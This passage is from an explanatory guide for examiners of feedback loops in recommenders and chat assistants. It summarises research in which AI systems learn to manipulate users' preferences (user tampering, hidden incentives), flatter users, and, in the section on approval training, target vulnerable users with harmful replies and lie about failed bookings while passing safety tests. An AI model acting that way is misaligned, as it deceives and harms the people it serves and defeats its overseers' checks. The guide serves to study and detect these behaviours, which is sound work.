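| Half | 0.33 | 46.4% |
| All | 0 | 47.6% (correct) |

Even a modest amount of independent data prevents the takeover here, but some error remains, and it grows as the areas differ more. With rates of 10 and 20 percent and half the weight on reports, the quieter area gets 26.8 percent of patrols instead of the 33.3 percent it should get. The calculation also assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how many occur, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

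"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes a repair that leaves the prediction software unchanged. If the police go to an area 90 percent of the time, the department discards 90 percent of the crimes that patrols discover there before adding the rest to the training data. This offsets the extra crimes recorded because police visit the area more often. In simulations that modeled patrol decisions as draws from an urn, the patrols settled at the correct shares. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that several American police forces had used, the repaired predictions moved around the correct share but stayed noisy. A video app could similarly give less weight to responses about videos it shows constantly, though that wouldn't help with videos it never shows.

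### What a rising metric can displace

Loop gain measures how far a system will move, but not whether the movement is harmful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when resources are limited and an objective omits some of what people want.

Suppose the video app can divide ten units of effort and screen space between w, which increases watching, and u, which makes the videos useful. The company measures only w, but the value to viewers is √w + √u, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before.

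| Watching (w) | Usefulness (u) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises both the metric and the value. If the company surveyed viewers during this period, it would find that the metric was a good guide. Moving on to (10, 0) doubles the metric but lowers the value from 4.47 to 3.16. Early success is therefore weak evidence about what further increases in the metric will do. The first step past the peak is the hardest to detect because it lowers the value by only half a percent, while the last step lowers it by about a fifth.

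Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that if an optimizer raises an incomplete objective as far as it will go and the process settles, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted quantity were still above that level, the optimizer could reduce it a little more and raise the objective again.

Their stronger result is that true value can fall without limit if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad on balance, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. The second condition fails in the ten-unit example, where usefulness can't go below zero and value can't go below 3.16. If the value were log w + log u instead, it would fall without limit as usefulness approached zero. An examiner can't tell from the theorem which of these curves better fits a real app.

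They also give a recommender example with four quantities. The objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best possible total is therefore 20, with 5 of each. Putting everything into the two measured quantities lowers the total to about 14, which is a serious but limited loss.

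### How far the argument reaches

The most important reason to doubt that a particular product follows this curve is that its budget may not be fixed. If engineers make the app better at finding videos, the app may gain resources overall. Suppose the ten units become fourteen, and the company puts ten into watching and four into usefulness. The value is then 5.16, higher than anything possible before, even though the company aimed only at watching. An examiner who claims that a metric displaces something valuable should be able to show what the two compete for, such as places in the feed or a product team's time.

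The measured quantity may also depend on the omitted one. Viewers who get nothing useful from the app may stop opening it, which lowers minutes watched and gives the company a reason to make the app useful again. This protection fails if viewers leave only after the period the objective covers.

Companies also change their objectives, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to an objective that stays fixed while an optimizer pursues it to the end. When they let a person revise the objective at regular intervals, they could guarantee improvement for a while, provided that the objective included the things that mattered most at the current margin and the system didn't move too far between revisions. The right thing to measure changes as the system improves. In the ten-unit example, an extra unit of watching is worth about twice as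 much as one of usefulness at (2, 8), the same at (5, 5), and a third as much at (9, 1).

The examiner can ask how much the system gives up for one more unit of the metric now, compared with a year ago, and whether anyone has checked since the system last changed substantially. If that amount has hardly changed, the argument from incomplete objectives gives little reason for alarm. Several years of rising metrics are poor reassurance if nobody knows whether it has changed.

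### What simulations can establish

Simulation compresses years into minutes and lets the examiner run the same population with and without a loop. The studies described here used it mainly to check theory. The credit and policing studies started from real data, but every study programmed in the response that closed the loop. The credit applicants changed their records by a formula, the user's interests moved by a fixed amount per click, and the Oakland patrols discovered crimes at the assumed true rate.

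That limits what we can conclude from the results about diversity, for example. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, whether more exploration or a larger catalogue protected variety depended on how the recommender chose items, and a different rule for boredom could also change the outcome. Field studies available at the time disagreed as well. Jiang and colleagues cite work on the film site MovieLens in which both the recommended films and those that users took up became less varied, but also several studies of online news that found evidence against such narrowing. On Facebook, researchers found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw. The simulation can produce narrowing at many speeds, or none, so its agreement with any one of these findings is weak evidence for the mechanism it models.

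A simulation is more informative when it compares systems under the same assumptions. Ensign and colleagues' repair moved patrols towards the correct shares in both the urn model and PredPol. That result is a reason to try the repair, but it doesn't show that the repair would work in a city where reporting varies between districts.

An examiner who builds a simulation from the map should vary the unmeasured assumptions, particularly the strength and delay of people's responses, and record where the conclusion changes. If the video app narrows at every gain in the plausible range of 0.3 to 0.9, the gain doesn't need to be measured precisely yet. If the app narrows only above 0.8, the boost experiment on real videos will be more useful than running the simulation again. The examiner should also leave part of the company's history out when building the simulation, such as the months after a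 major ranking change, and test whether the simulation predicts it. If it doesn't, the examiner shouldn't rely on its forecast for the next three years.

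## Checking whether the system gains by changing its users

A video app can raise minutes watched by serving its viewers better, by making them easier to please, or by driving away those who are hard to please. An examiner has to look at the training process to see which of these it rewards.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. The change may affect who uses the system or what each user responds to. Some of these shifts are desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

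An incentive for a shift exists whenever the shift would raise the system's score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if training wouldn't teach the system to act on it even with unlimited data and computing power, and revealed if it would. A system with a hidden incentive can still change people by accident, as the app did when three dull woodworking videos led to a feed of pranks, but training doesn't favor such changes for their later payoff.

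### A two-month example

Suppose the app picks one of three feeds for a viewer and shows it to her for two months. The first has misleading titles, which get her to open more videos until she stops trusting them. The second is a mixed feed. The third covers celebrity feuds, which bore her at first, but after a month she knows who everyone is and checks for news every night.

| Feed | Minutes a day, first month | Minutes a day, second month | Average |
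|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading titles | 34 | 20 | 27 |
| Mixed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Celebrity feuds | 24 | 44 | 34 |

A myopic system counts only the immediate result, here the first month, so it picks the misleading titles. A system that counts both months equally picks the feuds. If the viewer would have chosen the mixed feed at the start, neither system gives her what she wanted. The company could give the second month less weight, but with these numbers the system picks the mixed feed only if a minute in the second month counts for between 40 and 43 percent of a minute in the first.

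This horizon dilemma arises because a short horizon ignores slow harm, while a long one rewards the system for shaping people over time. We also can't tell from the minutes whether the shaping is bad, because they could be exactly the same if the third feed were a woodworking course that the viewer found hard at first and later loved.

### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the dilemma into mathematics. They let a person's way of evaluating things, θ, change over time, partly in response to what the system does. A recommender that maximizes total clicks then roughly maximizes

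U = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

where a is the system's action at each step and R is how the person rates it with the preferences they have at that moment. Nothing in the sum counts against changing θ.

In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the system pushes them on him, he rates the action at −100. That push turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further push at +100. Over two steps the ratings cancel out, and over three or more the best policy is always to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple, deterministic cases in which one action permanently changes a person. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, however low the rewards are at first.

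Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but loses users' trust later, so optimizing over a longer horizon removes the incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested this remedy. But a longer horizon could also reward slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits, that a system with a short horizon would not have had time to discover.

The incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them earns −10, −10, 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Influencing them earns more in total only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An examiner who finds no incentive at a horizon of one week or one year therefore can't assume there is none at three months.

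These examples are constructed and include no users, real or simulated. They show that neither "shorter is safer" nor "longer is safer" holds in general, but not how often real products resemble Bob's case.

### A unit test for hidden incentives

A unit test checks one small part of a program in isolation. Krueger and colleagues built two unit tests for training methods. Each gives the method an easy way to gain by changing future data, which it isn't supposed to do.

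In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to predict. A learner that keeps predicting above 0.5 is giving up accuracy now to make its later predictions easier.

The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, so that the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

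| Move now | After defecting last round | After cooperating last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating always loses half a point now and adds one point in the next round. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation here stands for giving up reward now to change the future, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, even though cooperation sounds like the better behavior. The equivalent in the video app would be a feed that chooses videos that bring fewer minutes tonight because they lead to more minutes next month.

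Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20 percent and randomly adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. The learners often failed when the population was large, even though each one still trained only on its present reward. They also failed more often when the replacements were more frequent.

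Part of the explanation is that the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period than the learner does. A learner that happens to cooperate gets better rewards later, scores well at the end of the interval, and is copied. A different outer method, used in place of population-based training, revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step, which fits this explanation.

Population-based training caused failures even with one-step intervals, so there must be another cause as well, which Krueger and colleagues suggest is a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to appear alongside good rewards. They checked this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, using no outer loop and giving no weight to future rewards. In three of the five runs they show, the learner still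 cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. An examiner therefore shouldn't accept a setting that gives no weight to future rewards as proof that the system ignores the future. The unit test takes little computation, so it can be run on the company's actual training procedure.

### Product tests as an outer loop

A company's A/B tests can have the same effect as population-based training. Suppose the app's product team tests the three feeds from the two-month example on random groups and keeps the one with the most minutes in the second month. It will keep the celebrity feuds, at 44 minutes, even if every model involved optimizes only for tonight. If the team decides after two weeks instead, it will probably keep the misleading titles. The examiner should record the horizon of each loop on the map, because the training horizon alone doesn't determine what the whole process rewards.

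Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment so that the next learner collects the benefit of any investment. This brought the unit test results back to nearly normal, though with ten learners and one-step intervals, the learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. A company could do something similar by moving users between versions during a test, but it would then learn little from the test about the long-run effect of either version.

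The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender. There, showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically remained. Because the researchers had programmed in some drift, the informative comparison is between equally accurate learners. Among these, population-based training caused more drift once accuracy passed about 60 percent and less drift below that, so a weak prototype may pass a check that a stronger version of the same system would fail.

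### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that is meant to look ahead. They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect people's interests and would gain by doing so. The system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

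The second definition also provides a test. An examiner with a simulator can train the system twice, once with users who change and once with users whose tastes stay fixed, and compare the results. In the two-month example, fixed tastes would make the misleading titles worth 34 minutes in both months, so a system with a two-month horizon would choose them. With viewers whose tastes change, it chooses the feuds, and the difference reveals the tampering. A system with a one-month horizon would choose the misleading titles both times and pass the test, although it still does slow harm. The test therefore can't replace measuring delayed effects.

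Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated readers of political news, ranging from strongly left to strongly right. In each episode, the recommender made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. The strongly left reader started with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two types. Showing partisan readers an article from the opposite side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a 75 percent chance. The researchers based this effect on studies of social media but simplified it heavily.

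Over 10,000 test episodes per reader, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode with left-wing readers finding out which side they were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, by which time they were more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, but didn't do this with the centrist, whose views it couldn't shift. The pattern also appeared with types of reader absent from its training.

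The gain was small, however. A crude policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stayed with the most-clicked one earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training consistently arrived at the manipulative policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also encouraging, since it suggests that a company might give up tampering without losing much reward. Both conclusions depend on the simulated polarization rule.

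### Estimating the change before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a check that a company could run before releasing a new recommender. The company trains a model on past records of what users were offered and what they chose, to infer each user's preferences and how they change. It then runs the new recommender on users simulated with this model.

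To judge the resulting shifts, the researchers compare them with two baselines that they treat as relatively safe: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which approximates having no recommender. They then ask how much the user would have valued the chosen items under each baseline.

The tests used only simulated users, with 10,000 recorded histories of ten steps each. The users began with similar tastes and moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to serve. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items, as judged by three sets of preferences. The "penalized" systems were trained on all three measures with equal weight, and the others only on the first.

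| Preferences used to judge | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's starting ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Those from a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by showing people things that had no value by their original standards. The myopic system shifted people in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, which left the penalized system below the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would accept it without pressure. The improvement in the lower two rows is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalized systems were trained on those measures.

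A company can't observe true preferences, so it would have to rely on the learned model. In the simulation, that model ranked the two long-horizon systems correctly but overrated the unpenalized one. It estimated the gap between them, summed over the three measures, at 6.0 points, when the true gap was 9.7. An examiner could use such a model to decide which release to investigate first, but shouldn't treat its estimate of the damage as a measurement. The method also requires assuming a rule for how preferences turn into choices, although the estimates stayed fairly accurate in tests where the assumed rule was somewhat wrong.

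### Whose preferences should count

The baselines are also open to dispute. A system that serves only a viewer's starting preferences would keep showing prank videos to someone who has outgrown them. Serving only those preferences can even make people unhappy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he became one. Judged by his original preferences, an assistant should push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting.

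They compared eight objectives of this kind, including the person's current, initial and final preferences. Each one either rewarded some influence that looks objectionable or was so restrictive that in many cases the system could do nothing. The strictest allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no system, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction. An examiner can't calculate which changes are legitimate, but can report whether viewers before the change, viewers after it and comparable viewers without it agree. If all three groups prefer the woodworking course, there is little disagreement to resolve.

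### Evidence from real users

All the experiments described so far in this section used simulated users or no users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. They wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and in 2024 Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. There is little field evidence that any deployed recommender plans to change its users, which is a serious objection to treating user tampering as an established harm.

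Planning is probably rare, because a real app has millions of videos and a payoff that arrives months later is hard to connect to one recommendation. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), which describes work on Spotify's recommendations, notes that the industry commonly trains models to predict brief engagement instead. That is changing at some companies. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for longer-term engagement.

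Recommendations can influence real people, at least in the laboratory. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants saw a system's prediction that they would like or dislike a song. The predictions shifted how they rated the songs, and a "dislike" prediction had more effect when they trusted the system more. This supports one step in the argument, but it doesn't show that the shift lasts or that any company's training exploits it.

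The best reply to the objection is that a system doesn't need to plan, because selection can keep any behavior that happens to change users profitably, as it did in the unit tests. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports a related result, in which language models trained on simulated user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

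*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized field experiment on a real platform, which is good evidence that a short push can have lasting effects through a recommender. The experiment followed a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their new behavior and rearranged their feeds, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. The recommender did not need to plan ahead for this to happen. The experiment is weaker evidence that selection favors harmful pushes, because people designed the campaign and the recommender may have discovered interests that users already had. The paper itself suggests using such campaigns to find hidden preferences.

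Selection can favor slow influence only if the company measures results late enough to detect the gain from it and keeps users on the same version until then. An examiner should therefore worry most about such selection when a company judges releases by long-run engagement alone. If the company judges them within days, clickbait is the greater concern.

An examiner who suspects actual planning can look for the pattern in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, where the system repeatedly shows a user items with a low predicted response and the user's engagement with something else later rises. Ordinary exploration also produces low-scoring recommendations, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of planning. The company could withhold those items from a random half of the users due to receive them. If later engagement is lower in that half than in the other, the items were affecting what users did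 next, and the examiner can ask the users who received them whether they welcome the change.

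## Examining chat assistants trained on user approval

A chat assistant has a short-term feedback loop when its developer trains it on users' ratings. Users give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer uses these ratings to adjust the next version. Users usually rate a reply before they have acted on any advice in it. Such training can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of accuracy or the users' interests.

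### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and tests in more detail.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added fresher data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

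A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favors the honest reply over the flattering one until w, the share of the weight placed on user approval, passes one third. Three changes that each move 12 percent of the total weight to approval would all pass if engineers tested them separately, but together they raise w to 36 percent, and training begins to favor flattery.

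OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes retraining the model without one of the changes. The thumbs signal is a likely cause of the flattery, but how much it contributed is unknown.

### What the checks before launch measured

OpenAI first scored the new model on stored test questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and those users seemed to like the model.

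Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, although they didn't flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over their unease and launched the model.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its thumbs ratings measured almost the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase. The ratings were likely to be good whether the replies had become more useful or just more flattering. A longer test with the same ratings might have had the same problem.

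A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem. In a simple version, the tester asks the same question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counts how often the answer changes to match. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a standard to test against. The expert testers gave the company another chance to catch the problem, but they had no agreed power to stop a launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when A/B results look good. An examiner can check that commitment by asking for an example of a launch that testers delayed.

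### Why this case surfaced in days

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

The fault was unusually easy to notice because a user could see the flattery in a single reply and compare it with replies from the week before. The change was abrupt and reached everyone at nearly the same time, and people complained. OpenAI still had the earlier version to go back to. In this case, the company needed a way to measure flattery more than a longer wait.

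In a subtler case, unwarranted agreement might increase slightly with each of many monthly releases. To detect this, an examiner can ask the current version and one from a year earlier the same questions, if the developer has kept the older version.

The fault could also affect only a few people. If 2 percent of users receive harmful replies half the time, a reviewer who reads one reply from each of 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 37 percent chance of seeing no harmful replies. If those users like the harmful replies, an A/B test based on ratings will show an improvement.

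### Models that learn whom to flatter

Williams and Carroll showed that training on approval can produce this second kind of fault. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with safety training, and wrote 128,000 opening situations in four settings where a reply could win approval without deserving it.

| Setting | Why the user approves | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
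| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The step feels good at first, which raises later ratings | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

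Another language model simulated the users and rated the assistant's replies. The researchers trained the assistant on replies marked good or bad, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds, even though new behavior could arise only through random variation in the replies.

In a later experiment, only some of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users appeared independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model targeted them with harmful replies and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It didn't need explicit hints of gullibility, because it could use other differences between the two groups.

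Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. Scores often barely moved after training, and when 2 percent of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training data, at up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on those tests. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage booking.

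The users were simulated, the researchers acknowledged that some of their reactions were unrealistic, and no conversation lasted more than two exchanges. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, though these too are small by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeting, but it doesn't show that any product does this.

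Training on ratings from paid raters carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply. When users do the rating, the model has their messages and perhaps a memory of earlier chats. An examiner should therefore compare replies across groups of users, using the developer's own conversations, because a set of outside questions may never contain the cue that triggers the harmful behavior.

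### What one conversation can do

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often assistants flatter users and how the flattery affects people. Across 11 models, the assistants affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

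That choice of posts can reveal only errors in the author's favor, and a model that gave verdicts by tossing a coin would score about as badly. The models endorsed harmful actions in 47 percent of the replies that explicitly took a side, but a typical model took a side on only about 1,400 of 6,560 statements. Explicit endorsements therefore made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their findings still hold when they also count implicit affirmation.

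The evidence about effects on people comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with an assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant either to affirm the user's actions or to disapprove of them.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
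|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with those who received disapproving ones. The live chat, which is the closest to ordinary use, gave the smallest effects. In all three experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent better. In the live chat, they were also 13 percent more inclined to come back. A developer who watched only ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering assistant was the better product.

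Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism that made people more willing to apologize. The experiments also measured intentions right after the conversation, so they don't show whether anyone later made up with a friend.

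### A simulated spiral

Flattery might have a greater effect over a long exchange, because each reply can affect what the user says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They use "delusional spiraling" to mean becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot. They cite almost 300 documented cases, which show that people have had such experiences but not how common they are or what caused them.

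In the simulation, a user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states one of them, with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of supporting the true claim, and tells her about one. When it replies impartially, it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the claim she just stated, even if it has to invent evidence. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her confidence by the rules of probability.

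Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One piece for the false claim raises her confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent, a second to 69 and a third to 77. As her confidence grows, she states the false claim more often, so a sycophantic chatbot supports it more often, which raises her confidence further in a reinforcing loop. She reaches 99 percent once she has seen 12 more pieces of evidence for the false claim than against it.

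The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never reached 99 percent confidence in the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did with one that was always sycophantic. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. When the user states the false claim, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a piece chosen at random. In the model, once her confidence in the false claim passes about 71 percent, a chatbot that always selects true evidence to flatter her view will on average push that confidence higher. An examiner who checks only whether the chatbot's statements are accurate would miss this effect.

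Warning the simulated users helped too, but when 10 to 50 percent of a chatbot's replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the users noticed the pattern and gave the replies less weight. They found it harder to detect sycophancy when the chatbot selected true statements than when it made things up.

This simulated user learns only from the chatbot. A skeptical friend or a newspaper would weaken the loop, much as residents' reports did in the policing model, so the rates are a poor guide to how many real people are at risk. The simulation is more useful for showing that neither accuracy nor a warning label is enough to rule out the problem.

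### Weeks of conversations

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that safety work focuses on vivid incidents and overlooks harm that builds up through daily use. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) adds that a reviewer looking for such harm may be unable to point to any single reply as wrong. Both papers give reasons to look for cumulative harm, but finding it takes an experiment that follows people over time.

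For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, on topics designed around actions that might be unwise.

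The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came 0.37 points closer to treating the chatbot as an equal of friends and family when they wanted advice. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent with others, intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

These effects are small, and the researchers had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The study is also weaker evidence that effects accumulate than its length suggests. The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and then persisted. Among the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew. That feeling grew even though the chatbot, unlike many commercial assistants now, kept no memory between conversations. Three weeks is too short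 to tell whether the effects would fade or increase over a year.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes another trial, in which Fang and colleagues followed chatbot users for four weeks and found no significant effect of the conditions they assigned. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Because they chose how much to use it, their loneliness may have led to the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

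### The same loop in a coding assistant

A coding assistant suggests lines of code, which the programmer accepts or rejects. If its developer trains it on those decisions, acceptance serves as the approval signal, like a thumbs-up for a chat assistant. A programmer may accept code that looks right and discover a bug in it a month later, after the acceptance has already counted as a success.

The acceptance rate can also rise while the assistant becomes less useful. Suppose it makes 100 suggestions and programmers accept 30. If it learns to offer only the 40 safest and they accept 24, the rate rises from 30 to 60 percent, but the programmers get less help. Sometimes fewer interruptions are worth that loss, so the examiner should look at both the acceptance rate and the number of accepted suggestions.

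Delayed effects are easier to check in code suggestions than in personal advice, because software teams keep a history of every change to their code. The examiner can measure how much of the accepted code remains after 90 days and how much someone had to repair. Before that, the examiner needs to establish whether data on which suggestions users accept are used in training, in product tests or in both.

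### Sycophancy measurements in late 2026

OpenAI says that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in GPT-5, and Anthropic says that its Opus 4.7 model showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 when users asked about relationships, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. These are the companies' own figures from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the products.

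Even a shared test may not yield a meaningful ranking. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short trials on eleven recent models. In each trial, they replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked again. Matching trials without the pushback show how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on moral questions 38.1 percentage points more often when the user confidently stated the opposite opinion than when the user didn't push back, but only 4.7 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points under stated opinions and 21.7 under mild doubt. Across the models, the rankings under these two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Effects were also nearly 40 points larger on questions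 where a model's own answers were close to evenly split, and people often seek advice on such questions. A single sycophancy score hides these differences and can also count a model that corrects a real mistake as if it had given in.

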